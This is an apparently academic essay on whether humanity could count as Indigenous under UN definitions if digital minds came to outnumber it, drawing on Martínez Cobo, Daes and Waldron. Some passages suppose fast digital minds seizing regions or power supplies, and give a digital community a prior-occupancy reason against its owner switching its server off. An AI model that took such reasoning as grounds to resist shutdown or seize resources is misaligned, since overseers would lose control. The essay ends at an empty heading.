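# Could Humanity Count as an Indigenous People? Prior Occupancy and Non-Dominance in a World Shared with Digital Minds

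## The Martínez Cobo definition and the case of digital minds

Indigenous peoples are groups that trace their history to the societies living on a territory before conquest or colonisation, and that still consider themselves distinct from the society that took over. The United Nations' *State of the World's Indigenous Peoples* estimated in the late 2000s that they numbered more than 370 million, in some 90 countries. No UN body has adopted a definition of the term. International practice relies largely on a working definition that José Martínez Cobo, a UN investigator, wrote in the 1980s. Its main tests are historical continuity with an earlier society, a sense of being distinct, and a non-dominant position in present-day society.

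Some philosophers now expect humans to share their societies with digital minds, which run on computer hardware and have interests that matter for their own sake. These minds could come to outnumber humans many times over. Humans would then be the earlier inhabitants of places where newcomers formed the majority, somewhat like Native Americans or Aboriginal Australians. Even if humans met the Martínez Cobo definition, they might not be able to use the protections that go with it, because those protections developed for groups living under laws made by others, and humans made the current laws themselves.

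### Origins of the UN study

Diplomats used the word "indigenous" long before anyone at the UN tried to define it. Erica-Irene Daes, who chaired the UN's Working Group on Indigenous Populations, reviewed that history for the group in *Standard-Setting Activities* (1996). She starts from the Latin, in which *indigenae* were people born in a place and *advenae* were people who came from elsewhere. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, the European powers promised to protect the "indigenous populations" of Africa, by which they meant the people under their own colonial rule. In 1938 the Pan-American Union instead used the word for descendants of the first inhabitants of the Americas who lived as marginal groups inside independent states, and this usage prevailed after the Second World War.

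In 1948 Bolivia asked the UN for a body to study the social problems of aboriginal populations, but the only practical result was a measure against chewing coca leaf in Bolivia and Peru. The UN's Sub-Commission on Prevention of Discrimination and Protection of Minorities did not recommend a full study until August 1970. The Economic and Social Council authorised it in May 1971, and that August the Sub-Commission appointed Martínez Cobo to examine discrimination against Indigenous populations and propose national and international measures to end it. He covered 37 countries and delivered 24 documents between 1981 and 1984. The UN printed his conclusions in *Study of the Problem of Discrimination against Indigenous Populations* (Martínez Cobo, 1987).

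After comparing the definitions in use across the 37 countries in his study, Martínez Cobo admitted in paragraph 365 that he was tempted to stop there. He went on because his preliminary report had promised a definition, and he called the result "purely provisional". In paragraphs 366 and 367 he presented it as material for criticism, from which others might draft something more formal. He thought a definition was needed because anyone enforcing a set of rights has to know which groups hold them.

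### What the definition requires

Paragraph 379 sets four conditions for an Indigenous group. The group must have "historical continuity with pre-invasion and pre-colonial societies" that developed on its territories. Its members must "consider themselves distinct" from other sectors of the society that now prevails in all or part of those territories. They must "form at present non-dominant sectors of society". They must also be determined to keep their ancestral territories and ethnic identity and pass them on to later generations, because both are the basis of their survival as a people with its own culture, institutions and law.

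Paragraph 380 spells out historical continuity, and the threshold is low. A group needs only one of six factors, provided that it has lasted for an extended period up to the present:

- occupation of ancestral land, or at least part of it
- common ancestry with the land's original occupants
- culture, either in general or in particulars such as religion, dress or livelihood
- language
- residence in certain parts of a country or certain regions of the world
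- "other relevant factors"

So a people that has lost its language and most of its land can still qualify by descent.

Under paragraphs 381 and 382, a person is Indigenous if they identify as Indigenous and the group accepts them as a member. Outsiders have no say, because Martínez Cobo thought nobody should define Indigenous populations through the values of the dominant society around them. Applied to humanity, the rule would let humans decide whether an emulation, a digital mind that copies the structure of a particular human brain, was one of them.

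The wording also presupposes that an Indigenous group is one sector of a larger society, and humanity today is not part of one. The definition could apply to humanity, if at all, only once digital minds count as members of the same society. That depends partly on their legal status, which humans would decide.

### Other international texts

Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), from 1989, binds the states that have ratified it. Article 1 covers two kinds of peoples. "Tribal" peoples differ from the rest of the nation in their social, cultural and economic conditions, and live at least partly under their own customs or under special laws. "Indigenous" peoples descend from the population that inhabited the country or region at the time of conquest, colonisation or the drawing of the present state borders, and keep at least some of their own institutions. For both, self-identification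 is a fundamental criterion.

Article 1 contains no test of non-dominance. It also gives tribal and Indigenous peoples the same rights, which led Daes to conclude that the ILO had merged the two categories into a single broad test of distinctness. One could infer that a human community keeping its own laws in a mostly digital country might count as tribal without proving that humans were there first, though the drafters did not have such a case in mind.

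The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples does not define indigenous peoples. The General Assembly adopted it on 13 September 2007 by 143 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions (United Nations, 2007). Article 33 leaves each people to determine its own identity and membership. The lack of a definition was deliberate, as Indigenous organisations had opposed a formal one for years and many governments agreed with them. In 1997 the Working Group concluded that a global definition was not possible at that time.

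Bangladesh and India, however, wanted a clear definition, as did some Indigenous representatives from Asia, whose governments denied that they existed. Ribot Hatano, a member of the Working Group, asked how Indigenous organisations could put their number at 300 million without some standard for counting. In practice, the standard has mostly been the provisional definition. A representative of the Sami Council told the Working Group that the definition's criteria were adequate for deciding who was Indigenous, and the United Nations still describes it as the commonly accepted understanding. It has considerable authority as a guide but no legal force of its own, so meeting every criterion would not by itself give humanity any rights.

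Daes's paper ends with a list of her own, drawn from a century of practice. It has four factors:

- priority in time in occupying and using a specific territory
- the voluntary continuation of a distinct culture
- self-identification as a distinct group, together with recognition by other groups or by the state
- an experience of subjugation, marginalisation, dispossession, exclusion or discrimination, whether or not it persists

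Daes insisted that these were factors present to a greater or lesser degree in different places, not a definition. She did not explain why arriving earlier should matter. Philosophers disagree about whether a group must have been first on the land for this to matter, or only already there when others arrived.

Daes's fourth factor concerns what has happened to a group, whereas Martínez Cobo's non-dominance criterion concerns the group's position now. Under Daes's factor, a people that has recovered its power can still be Indigenous. Humans could meet Martínez Cobo's criterion without meeting Daes's. A human population that kept losing elections to a digital majority would plausibly be non-dominant, but it is much less clear that it would have suffered any of the harms Daes lists.

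### Indigenous peoples, peoples and minorities

International law distinguishes minorities, peoples and Indigenous peoples but has no agreed definition of any of them. A minority is, roughly, a group that is smaller than the rest of a state's population and has its own culture, religion or language. A people is a group that holds the right of self-determination under Article 1 of the two 1966 human rights covenants. Daes distinguished Indigenous peoples from minorities by two features that nobody had ever associated with minorities: priority in time and attachment to a particular territory. These features do not distinguish Indigenous peoples from peoples in general, who also have homelands and histories in them.

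Daes distinguishes the two by a single historical fact, that the groups usually called Indigenous were unable to take part in building the modern state in which they live. If she is right, this weakens the case for counting humanity as Indigenous, because humans built every existing state. Humans who became a small minority in Canada or Japan would still belong to the peoples that founded those countries. The case would be stronger if a digital majority dissolved the old state and set up a new one without letting humans take part.

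The category matters because different rights come with it. Article 27 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right of members of minorities to enjoy their culture, religion and language with others in their group. Indigenous claimants have used it with some success. Canada denied Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman, the right to live on her reserve because she had married a non-Indian, and the UN's Human Rights Committee found that this violated her right to her culture. In a later case that the Lubicon Lake Band brought against Canada, the committee held that Article 27 also covers economic activities that are part of a community's culture.

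Indigenous status adds rights that belong to the group. Under the 2007 Declaration, these include self-determination, self-government in internal affairs, ownership of traditional lands and resources, redress for land taken without consent, and protection against forced removal. States must also consult Indigenous peoples, and seek their free, prior and informed consent, before passing laws that affect them. The Declaration is not a treaty, and much depends on each state's own law. Even so, title to land and a right to consultation would clearly be useful to a human population with few votes.

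### Why digital minds could multiply quickly

Nobody has yet established that a digital mind exists. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) say it is not obvious whether present or near-term AI systems are conscious to some degree, but they hold that a sufficiently faithful future emulation of a human brain would be conscious.

The argument about numbers comes from an earlier paper by the same two philosophers, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020). Software can be copied exactly and almost instantly wherever there is hardware to run it, and manufacturers can keep adding hardware for as long as the minds running on it earn enough to pay for it. A human pregnancy takes nine months and produces an infant, while a copied mind starts work as an adult. A digital population could therefore grow as much in a fraction of one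 lifetime as a human population would in several centuries. If it doubled every year, to take an arbitrary rate, it would go from 1 billion to 80 billion in a little over six years, whereas humans needed more than two centuries to go from 1 billion to 8 billion.

The cost of living points in the same direction. A digital mind needs computing power and electricity, which Shulman and Bostrom expect to become far cheaper than food, housing and transport for a human. They imagine a case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month keeps ten digital minds running for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1. If competition then drove wages down to what a digital mind needs to survive, humans could not live on them.

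Speed also matters when comparing the two populations, because a headcount doesn't measure how much time each mind experiences. Computer chips already cycle millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and the two philosophers think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than a brain, given enough hardware. For a mind running a thousand times faster than a human, the four years between elections would last four thousand subjective years.

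All of this depends on digital minds being possible, someone paying for the hardware, and governments allowing the copying, so it is not a forecast. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, societies must either regulate their creation or change the rule of one person, one vote. If governments did neither, then on the earlier paper's reasoning, ordinary democratic principles would entitle a digital supermajority to political control, including over the system of property rights.

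### Whether anyone has called humanity Indigenous

Searches of the web and of research preprints found no author who applies the Martínez Cobo definition, or any other legal test of indigeneity, to humanity as a whole. A few writers come close. Shulman and Bostrom call present-day humans "incumbents" and compare protecting them with protecting expensive minorities, among which they list the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family, but not Indigenous peoples. The historian Yuval Noah Harari described AIs as a coming wave of millions of immigrants in remarks at Davos in January 2026, as reported by The Christian Post. That casts humans as the established population, but his subject was immigration and national identity.

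Coyne (2026), in *AI and autochthony*, uses the vocabulary closest to this report's. An autochthon is someone who claims to have sprung from the soil of a place, and Coyne thinks that AI pulls societies away from that kind of rootedness. He also calls the machines themselves autochthons, because robots, like the earth-born figures of myth, have no parents. Spodek (2025), in *If rivers and animals are people, then are no human people indigenous*, asks whether, if animals are people, the first humans to cross into the Americas were colonisers.

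Other writers have discussed, without reference to AI, how far the concept can stretch. The essay *Earthly Indigeneity* points out that some migrant communities can now claim Indigenous status, so holding a territory and being Indigenous no longer always go together. By contrast, Mathias Risse of Harvard University argues that having roots in a place before later invaders would alone give Indigenous peoples too little in common, and that the Declaration points to a wider set of shared concerns.

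The best precedent for a universal claim comes from Martínez Cobo's inquiries about Africa. His study covered 37 countries, none of them African. Those who replied to his requests for information denied that African countries had Indigenous populations, said that every group there was Indigenous, or did both. Either answer left no particular group to protect. Daes later suggested avoiding this problem by treating Indigenous peoples as native to their own ancestral territories within a state, and not merely to the wider region. "Humans are indigenous to Earth" is a regional claim on a larger scale. It would also put the Sami and the Maliseet in the same category as the states that took their land. Anyone making the case for humanity has to explain why it would not leave existing Indigenous peoples without specific protection, as those replies did in Africa.

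### A three-stage example

The definition is easier to test with invented numbers. Suppose that the human population stays at 8 billion and every human has a vote in a single world electorate. The digital population grows in three stages, and its legal position changes as it grows.

| Stage | Humans | Digital minds | Legal position of digital minds | Human share of population | Human share of voters |
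|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 8 billion | 1 billion | No legal standing | 89% | 100% |
| Middle | 8 billion | 8 billion | Property, but no vote | 50% | 100% |
| Late | 8 billion | 80 billion | Equal votes | 9% | 9% |

In the early stage humans dominate by any measure. In the middle stage they are only half the population but still choose every government. By the late stage they are 8 billion of 88 billion voters. Their true share would be lower, because many humans are too young to vote. It would also depend on how the law counted copies of digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact duplicate might be a new person or only another instance of the original.

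With nine per cent of the vote, humans could still affect results. If they all voted together, they would carry any proposal that more than 36 billion of the 80 billion digital voters (45 per cent) supported, so they would decide the result whenever digital opinion divided evenly. But exact copies of one mind may well agree on most things, and a bloc of 45 billion digital voters would win every vote whatever the humans did.

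## Prior occupancy as a ground for rights

Once digital minds had equal votes and outnumbered humans ten to one, humans could no longer protect themselves by voting. They would need another ground for keeping their land and institutions, and the obvious one is that they were there first. Daes left open why that should matter. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, tried to answer that question in a December 2002 lecture in Wellington, published as *Indigeneity? First Peoples and Last Occupancy* in the New Zealand Journal of Public and International Law (2003).

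Waldron thinks that having been there earlier gives Indigenous peoples a much weaker claim than their advocates suppose. His main example was the Māori and the European settlers of New Zealand, and he did not consider digital minds, so applying his argument to humanity is an extrapolation. The extrapolation is worth attempting because he separates two principles that people usually conflate, and humanity has a much stronger claim under one than under the other.

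### Two definitions and two principles

Waldron finds two definitions of "indigenous" in use. One covers descendants of the first human inhabitants of a land, and the other covers descendants of whoever was living there when European colonists arrived. The World Council of Indigenous Peoples has used both. In 1975 it spoke of descendants of "the earliest populations living in the area", and in a 1984 draft covenant it spoke of peoples who lived in a territory before a colonising population entered. In New Zealand and Australia both definitions plausibly pick out the same people. In India they pick out different people, because the first inhabitants were Stone Age settlers who came before the Indo-Aryan invasions, the Mughals and the British, whereas the society that the British found was a mixture of everyone who had come since.

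The Martínez Cobo definition and Convention 169 mostly follow the arrival-based version, although one of Martínez Cobo's six continuity factors is ancestry shared with a land's original occupants.

A people is always Indigenous to some territory. In the arrival-based version it is also Indigenous relative to some later people, so the Māori are Indigenous to New Zealand and Indigenous relative to Europeans. This second relation is the important one for humanity, which would become Indigenous only when digital minds appeared, and only in relation to them. That eases the problem of a status that everyone shares, which Martínez Cobo met in Africa. The Sami could be Indigenous relative to the Norwegian state while Sami and Norwegians alike were Indigenous relative to digital minds, and this would give Norwegians no new claim against the Sami.

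Each definition rests on a principle. Under first occupancy, whoever first takes possession of land, without displacing anyone, gains title to it. Under prior occupancy, newcomers must not disturb an established order, however that order arose. Waldron complains that defenders of Indigenous rights pick whichever principle suits them at the moment, although the two require very different things of a people's history.

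### Why first occupancy needs a peaceful beginning

The argument from first occupancy is that the first person to use empty land disturbs nobody and so needs no one's permission, while anyone who comes later would disturb the holder and so needs the holder's consent. Title can then pass by sale, gift or treaty, and each transfer is valid if the one before it was. The American philosopher Robert Nozick built a theory of property on this pattern in 1974. The argument's moral force comes entirely from the first step, in which someone acquired land without disturbing anyone. If the earliest identifiable holder took the land by war, that holder's successors have no claim under this principle.

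This causes trouble even for the Māori, who look like the easiest case. Waldron points out that Polynesian seafarers settled New Zealand in separate groups, which grew into tribes and fought wars of conquest against one another. F. M. Brookfield, a New Zealand legal scholar, suggested that such conquests might be legitimate among tribes whose shared custom accepted them. Waldron answers that a custom of accepting conquest does not make a war a peaceful occupation. Calling the Māori one people does not help either, because it only hides the conquests.

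Humanity is in a worse position, because people have taken most of the world's inhabited land by force at one time or another. A defender of humanity's claim could reply that those wars were all between humans, and that humanity as a whole took nothing from any digital mind. But title goes to whoever occupied the land, and humanity has never acted as a single occupier. Even if humanity did hold title, it would belong to all humans in common, which would not secure anyone's house or any country's borders.

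Other animals lived almost everywhere before humans did. Waldron describes occupancy broadly enough to include hunting, gathering and recreation by a person or community. A wolf pack also hunts over a range and defends it. To exclude the wolves, a defender of human title has to add a condition, such as an intention to own the land or a certain level of intelligence.

Conditions of this kind have been used to deny Indigenous peoples' rights to their land. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke required labour and cultivation, and concluded that the peoples he took for nomadic hunters in America had no title to their land. In *Against Supersession* (2011), Douglas Sanderson, a legal scholar and member of the Opaskwayak Cree Nation, quotes the lawyer Felix Cohen's observation that judges who described Indians as "roaming, wandering, or roving", words commonly used for buffalo and wolves,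 could be expected to deny their property rights. If intelligence decided whose occupation counted, digital minds more intelligent than humans could use the same test to disregard human occupation.

Even a peaceful first occupant holds land subject to a condition. Locke said that there must be "enough and as good left for others", and Waldron knows of no property theorist who now defends first occupancy without some such proviso. Most theorists accept that the proviso can also call a holding into question later, when circumstances change. An owner who keeps far more than they need while new arrivals have nothing acts unjustly, even if they never displaced anyone. If digital minds have interests that matter, they are among these others, and they would need electricity and sites for their computers. But the proviso assumes that people do not choose how much they need. A digital population that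 could copy itself could increase its needs at will, and it is unclear how much an owner would then have to give up.

Waldron also raises a political worry, citing the legal scholar Benedict Kingsbury's warning that special rights for the earliest occupants could encourage chauvinist movements all over India, because calling some people indigenous to a place exposes everyone else there to attack as outsiders. Humans who based their claims on having been first could likewise come to treat digital minds as having no legitimate place anywhere.

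### What prior occupancy gives humans

None of this history matters under prior occupancy. The principle rests on people's interest in stability, security and peace. It holds that an existing distribution of land or authority deserves respect because people have built their lives around it. Waldron quotes the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who thought that disturbing anyone in "actual and long possession of territory" went against the general interests of mankind. A European settler might have wondered whether a Māori chief had won his land by conquest, but the answer made no difference under prior occupancy because a working legal and political order already existed when the settler arrived.

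Humans easily meet the requirement of prior occupancy. Digital minds would appear in a world where 8 billion people already relied on the courts and land registers of about two hundred states. It would not matter that the Normans took England by force, or that wolves lived there before humans.

This protection is only a presumption, however. Waldron says that slavery calls for redress no matter how long it has lasted. That exception would apply most clearly at the early stage of the three-stage example, when 1 billion digital minds have no legal standing. If those minds had interests that mattered and their owners could sell or delete them at will, ownership of digital minds would have the weakest claim to protection of any part of the human order. Human homes, farms and parliaments could still deserve protection.

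There is also some doubt whether earlier occupation matters in itself. *Prior Occupation and Schismatic Principles* (Newman, 2007) examines how Canadian courts use it. In *Delgamuukw*, a 1997 case about land in British Columbia, the Supreme Court of Canada held that a group claiming Aboriginal title must have occupied the land before the Crown asserted sovereignty, and that its occupation must have been exclusive at that date. A group that relies on its present occupation as proof must show continuity between its present and pre-sovereignty occupation.

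Newman considers three reasons for giving prior occupation this weight: it promotes economic efficiency, it creates a natural right of ownership, and it protects a person's or group's identity. He finds that none both fits the case law and makes moral sense. He thinks the courts have been using prior occupation as a stand-in for a community's connection to its land, which he considers more important.

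If he is right, the claim belongs to particular communities more than to humans in general. A fishing village has a connection of this kind, but an investment fund that owns empty plots does not, even if all its shareholders are human. Many of the strongest claims would belong to existing Indigenous peoples.

### How newcomers acquire the same protection

If the newcomers displace the established order anyway, prior occupancy is a reason to condemn them at the time. But if they stay and build farms, courts and settled lives of their own, they too have an established order, which the principle protects for the same reason it protected the old one. The original inhabitants never had to show that they had acquired their land honestly, so the newcomers don't have to either.

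Waldron's main conclusion in the lecture is that the protection prior occupancy gave to Māori society in 1840 had passed by 2002 to the New Zealand that replaced it. He allows that an order may not yet be settled if the demand to reverse the wrong comes soon after it. After a century or two, he thinks, restoring the earlier order would itself be the kind of disruption that prior occupancy rules out. People may have other good reasons for changing an unfair society, but those reasons do not depend on who was there earlier.

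The original inhabitants therefore face a dilemma. If they ask for an inquiry into how everyone acquired their land, their own conquests count against them, but if they oppose any such inquiry, they also shield the people who conquered them. Humans would face the same dilemma. Prior occupancy is a strong reason not to displace them, but a weak reason to restore their position long after they have been displaced.

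Waldron reaches a similar conclusion by another route. He argues that a change of circumstances can make a situation just even though an injustice created it, which he calls supersession. He imagines two societies on a large plain, each with its own source of water. The northern society unjustly attacks the southern one and forces it to share its water. Later the northern source dries up, and justice now requires the sharing that the northerners had already imposed. Their claim rests on their need for water, not on how long they have been there.

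In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, Waldron (2004) considers a harder case, in which the invaders could have reached another water source if they had stayed at home and are stranded only because they invaded. He would still let them drink, which means that facts created by an injustice can change what justice requires. The argument for letting them drink is clearest for their infant children, who did nothing wrong and might die on the journey back.

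Waldron thinks the passage of time matters only through what tends to change with it, and he discusses three such things: population and resources, people's attachments and expectations, and the balance of force. In New Zealand the settled population is about twenty times what it was in 1840, and no other country would take in the millions of people whose ancestors came from Europe. The balance of force matters under a theory he takes from David Hume, in which property begins when people stop fighting and agree to respect what each has managed to keep. If humans were weaker than digital minds, they could expect little from such an agreement.

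On population, the 80 billion digital minds in the late stage would resemble Waldron's New Zealanders if going back to the world before them left them with no hardware to run on. But Bostrom and Shulman argue that moving a digital mind from one computer to another can satisfy its interest in survival, and need not be objectionable if the mind consents. If there were spare hardware elsewhere, the digital minds would be more like the Israeli settlers in the territories occupied in 1967, with whom Waldron contrasts the New Zealanders. He considers their settlements unjust, and notes that all of them lie within a day's walk of a state that would take the settlers back.

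Humans are much harder to move than digital minds because they need air, water and farmland, which only Earth has. In a real shortage, supersession would work in humans' favour. They would have a claim to a share of what they needed to live, even if digital minds held good title to all of it.

Many people object that supersession rewards injustice if the wrongdoer can hold out long enough. Waldron replies that his thesis doesn't excuse a wrong while it is happening. He says people should stop an injustice under way and reverse a completed one as soon as they can, and that this is more urgent because the injustice may later become irreversible. The reply is good as long as the victims have time to act.

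### Whose clock settles an expectation

Minds running at 1,000 times human speed would live through a subjective century in about 36 days. They would live through the equivalent of the 162 years between the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, in which Māori chiefs ceded sovereignty to Britain, and Waldron's lecture in 59 days. If a century or two of settled life protects a new order, they could claim that protection within three months of seizing a region.

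Human courts could not keep up with minds running at that speed. Sanderson notes that the *Delgamuukw* trial took 374 days of evidence and testimony, and such minds would experience those days alone as more than a thousand years.

Bostrom and Shulman raise a related worry about security. They take subjective time to be proportional to the speed of computation. If wars, revolutions and expropriations kept happening as often as they have historically, but in digital minds' subjective time, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. For example, if digital minds ran a thousand times faster than humans, one upheaval per subjective century would mean ten a year, or 800 in an 80-year life. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require an extremely stable peace and lasting economic protections. This is one argument for setting up schemes in advance to preserve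 human property.

Expectations might settle at the pace of digital minds or at the pace of humans, and no single answer covers every case. Waldron denies that the passage of time matters by itself, so it is better to ask, for each thing that changes, what determines how fast it changes.

Digital newcomers that think faster than humans would also form attachments in less calendar time. Waldron follows Hume in thinking that people become attached to what they have long used, and he gives this attachment some moral weight even when it began with a theft. A digital mind that spent a subjective century organising its work around a particular power station, over 36 calendar days, would have had as long to grow attached to it as a human family that had worked the same farm for a century. Anyone who thinks that digital experience matters can hardly dismiss this attachment because so little calendar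 time has passed.

But Waldron also expects the attachment of the dispossessed to fade, because someone who lost their land decades ago must have found some other way to live in the meantime. That adjustment happens at human speed. Thirty-six days after an eviction, a farmer's crops may still be standing in the field. In New Zealand the settlers and the Māori lived at the same speed, so the settlers' attachment could grow while that of the Māori faded. Fast minds would have had time to become attached to a place before the humans' attachment faded. Both groups would then have live attachments to the same place. They would need to share it or compensate one another, but nothing would yet have superseded the injustice. So if Waldron's account of attachment is right, the slower party's timescale should determine when a human claim lapses through disuse.

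Expectations also need to be reasonable. Loewe (2024), in *Compensation and Overcoming of Historical Injustice*, argues that citizens' legitimate expectations would strengthen Waldron's thesis and that Waldron pays them too little attention. Such expectations would strengthen it less where the previous owners are alive and protesting in court, because the new occupants then have good reason to doubt that they can stay, however many subjective years they wait.

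Waldron cites Jeremy Bentham's view that expectations about property come mainly from the law, and warns that a government that starts by backing unjust possession may later find it wrong to stop. A court order issued in the first few days that declares the new holdings provisional could therefore help humans more than a favourable judgment three years later.

Need is a harder problem because it can arise without much time passing. With enough hardware, an occupying group of digital minds could make a billion copies of its members in an afternoon. Each copy would be as innocent as the infants in Waldron's example and would depend on the seized power supply. Waldron could not easily reject the copies' claims, because he holds that justice must respond to people in need even when an injustice put them in that position, and he refuses to withhold what justice requires in order to deter future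 wrongdoers.

Bostrom and Shulman give more weight to incentives. They suggest that the law might limit the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication, even if those copies had the same moral status as other minds. A court could combine the two views by giving the copies enough computing power to live on, but no title to the region or additional votes. That would remove much of the reward for copying, but not all, because humans would still have to give up some of the power supply.

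### Which replies to Waldron survive

In *Against Supersession*, Sanderson rejects three of Waldron's arguments. The first is that nobody can put the victims where they would have been without the injustice, because nobody can know how things would have gone. The second is that entitlements fade over time, and the third is that new circumstances can make an unjust situation just. Part of Sanderson's objection is that Waldron treats continuing wrongs against living Indigenous people as history. He accepts that circumstances have changed, but holds that people must still face the injustice as it exists today, even at some sacrifice.

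It would be much easier to work out what would have happened otherwise in the case of humans displaced by fast minds. Most of the victims would still be alive after 36 days, and many after 36 years, and there would still be witnesses and records. Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, reserves the term "historical injustice" for wrongs committed generations ago by and against people who have since died, because more recent wrongs do not raise the same philosophical difficulties. A seizure could therefore still be an ordinary recent wrong to its human victims even if it seemed ancient to digital minds.

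Sanderson answers the idea that entitlements fade by citing the common law on lost property. A finder's title is good against everyone except a person with an earlier title, and the owner's title survives the owner's absence. This reply is more useful to humanity than first occupancy because such titles are relative. Humans would need only a better claim than the digital minds, without having to prove a peaceful beginning, and Indigenous peoples could still have a better claim than the states around them.

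The law of lost property does not rebut the argument from need, however. Waldron can agree that the southerners own their water and still deny that they may keep it from people dying of thirst beside it. But one can dispute how much the thirsty people gain. Sanderson cites the philosopher Cara Nine, who argues that changed circumstances give occupants at most a right to live in a territory, without political authority over it. That seems right, since thirst entitles the northerners to drink but not to run the southerners' government. Digital minds in need would likewise have a claim to electricity and hardware, but would have to justify political power in some other way, most likely by an appeal to equal votes.

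Other replies give up on returning the land and defend other kinds of redress. Lambrecht starts from Caleb Harrison's distinction between restitution, which returns the thing itself, and reparation, which makes amends in other ways. Someone who steals a bicycle and destroys it cannot return it, but still owes money and perhaps an apology. Lambrecht adds that the claim should rest on having been wronged, whether or not the wrong left the claimant worse off. Otherwise it is hard to defend the claims of the victims' descendants, because many of them would never have been born if history had gone differently, and so it is hard to say that the injustice made their lives worse. The argument for reparation survives, and Waldron himself treats compensation as a separate question from return. But reparation would help humans only after they had lost what they wanted to keep.

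Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, accepts that supersession can happen, but only in limited circumstances, and doubts that the colonisation of Australia meets the conditions. Waldron, replying to critics in 2022, said that an injustice can be superseded to varying degrees. Both points are sound, so humans could keep part of what they had even after circumstances have changed a great deal.

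The reply with the most troubling application to humans concerns who decides which circumstances matter morally. In *The Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*, Christie quotes Waldron's admission in his original 1992 article that everything depends on "which circumstances are taken to be morally significant". Christie asks whose idea of justice settles that question in a dispute between Indigenous peoples and a settler state. In the late stage of the example, digital voters and judges could settle it. They could accept Waldron's whole theory and still treat their own subjective centuries of use as significant and human attachment to the land as a minor consideration.

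### What humans actually occupy

Prior occupancy protects only what a group already occupies. For humans that includes nearly all the habitable land on Earth, but not most of space. People have visited the Moon, and small crews live in orbit, but Waldron's example of the first European whalers to reach New Zealand's sub-Antarctic islands suggests that this is not enough to make humans indigenous there. No humans had been to the islands before the whalers, yet he thinks it would be silly to call them indigenous. He notes that people who speak of indigenous peoples usually emphasise a life made in a place over many generations. Human law is also an obstacle, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from appropriating the Moon or the planets by occupation or any other means.

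If digital minds settled Mars before humans did, they would be unusual among first occupants in having displaced no earlier inhabitants, not even animals, as far as anyone knows. First occupancy, which does little to support human claims on Earth, would therefore favour digital minds on Mars. Humans who arrived later would have to rely on Locke's condition that the first occupants leave enough and as good for others.

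Computing capacity raises a similar problem. Existing computers belong to people, companies and governments, and prior occupancy is a reason to respect that ownership, but nobody can occupy a computer that does not yet exist. If total capacity doubled every year while humans kept only the machines they have now, the human share would fall below a tenth of one per cent within ten years, even though nobody had taken anything from them. Humans could still charge for the land, minerals and electricity that new machines required, for as long as manufacturers needed supplies from Earth, but they could do so as ordinary owners whether or not they had been there first.

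Digital minds could live even on computers that humans own. Bostrom and Shulman write of the economic interests of "occupant digital minds" inside privately owned machines. Suppose a community of fast minds had lived on one server for several subjective centuries under its own settled rules, and the human owner wanted to switch the server off. No human would ever have lived there, and the community's prior occupancy would be a reason for the owner to leave the server running.

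## Historical continuity, and whether made minds can count as invaders

Waldron's principle of prior occupancy protects an established order against newcomers wherever they came from. The Martínez Cobo definition is narrower because its first condition is historical continuity with "pre-invasion and pre-colonial societies", which seems to require an invasion or a colony as well as an earlier population. Humans could easily show continuity. But digital minds would come into existence on Earth, in buildings that humans own, so it is hard to say where they would have invaded from.

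### The six factors applied to humans

Martínez Cobo listed six factors, any one of which is enough to show historical continuity. He wrote them for particular peoples, and they give odd results for humanity as a whole.

Humanity meets the test of occupying ancestral land if the group is all of humanity and the land is Earth. It would do so even though most people today don't live where their distant ancestors did, and even if it lost a whole continent to digital minds. A people usually fails this test because it moved away or was driven out. José Bengoa, an alternate member of the UN's Working Group, thought a requirement of continuity dangerous for that reason. Daes reports that he pointed to the many Indigenous peoples who had lost their land by force, or now lived in cities, and had still kept their identity.

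Common ancestry with the original occupants is just as easy to show, since every human descends from earlier humans. Culture and language are harder to apply because humanity has no single culture or language, though nearly every human community continues some earlier one. These two factors would also do little to distinguish humans from digital minds. Developers train today's language models on human writing, and a digital mind trained the same way might have Danish as its main language and know more Danish poetry than any Dane.

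Humanity arguably fails only one factor, residence in "certain regions of the world", because humans live in every region. It would begin to meet this factor if digital minds confined humans to reserves or settled places where no humans lived. The sixth factor, "other relevant factors", could cover almost anything.

Humanity therefore passes the test of historical continuity, but too easily for the result to mean much. In the countries that Martínez Cobo studied, the practical problem was to tell some humans from others. Descent from a land's original occupants does this by distinguishing, for example, a Maliseet family from other Canadians. But all humans descend from earlier humans, so that descent can only distinguish them once there are minds that lack it.

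### Arrival and conquest in the two definitions

The definition in the final study, which the UN issued in 1986, was Martínez Cobo's second. His first, a working definition, appeared in his preliminary report of June 1972. Daes reprinted both in a 1995 note for the Working Group. The earlier definition is much more specific about the newcomers.

| | 1972 working definition | 1986 definition |
|---|---|---|
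| Newcomers | People of a different culture or ethnic origin, from other parts of the world | No description |
| What they did | Overcame the inhabitants by conquest, settlement or other means | Invaded or colonised, by implication |
| Link with the earlier society | Descent | Any one of six factors, including descent |
| Way of life today | Closer to the group's own customs than to the country's institutions | Determination to preserve territory and identity |
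| Position today | Under a state that mainly reflects other, predominant groups | Non-dominant sector of society |

Digital minds do not fit the 1972 wording, at least when the territory in question is the whole world. The wording requires that the inhabitants were already there when others "arrived there from other parts of the world", and in this case newcomers would have no other part to arrive from.

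In paragraph 45 of the 1972 preliminary report, Martínez Cobo relaxed the requirement of conquest by including isolated or marginal groups that nobody had conquered or colonised. He gave three reasons: their ancestors were in the country when other groups arrived, isolation had kept their customs almost intact, and they now lived, even if only formally, under a state whose character was alien to them. A people could therefore be Indigenous without having been conquered, but other groups still had to have arrived after them.

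By 1986 the phrase about other parts of the world was gone. Paragraph 379 does not specify who the invaders were or how far they had travelled. But in paragraph 376 Martínez Cobo described Indigenous peoples as seeing themselves as successors of the nations that existed before "the coming of the invaders", who eventually prevailed and imposed "colonial or other forms of subjugation". He evidently still had people from elsewhere in mind. The final wording could cover a different kind of newcomer, but there is no sign that he intended it to.

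### Creation and invasion

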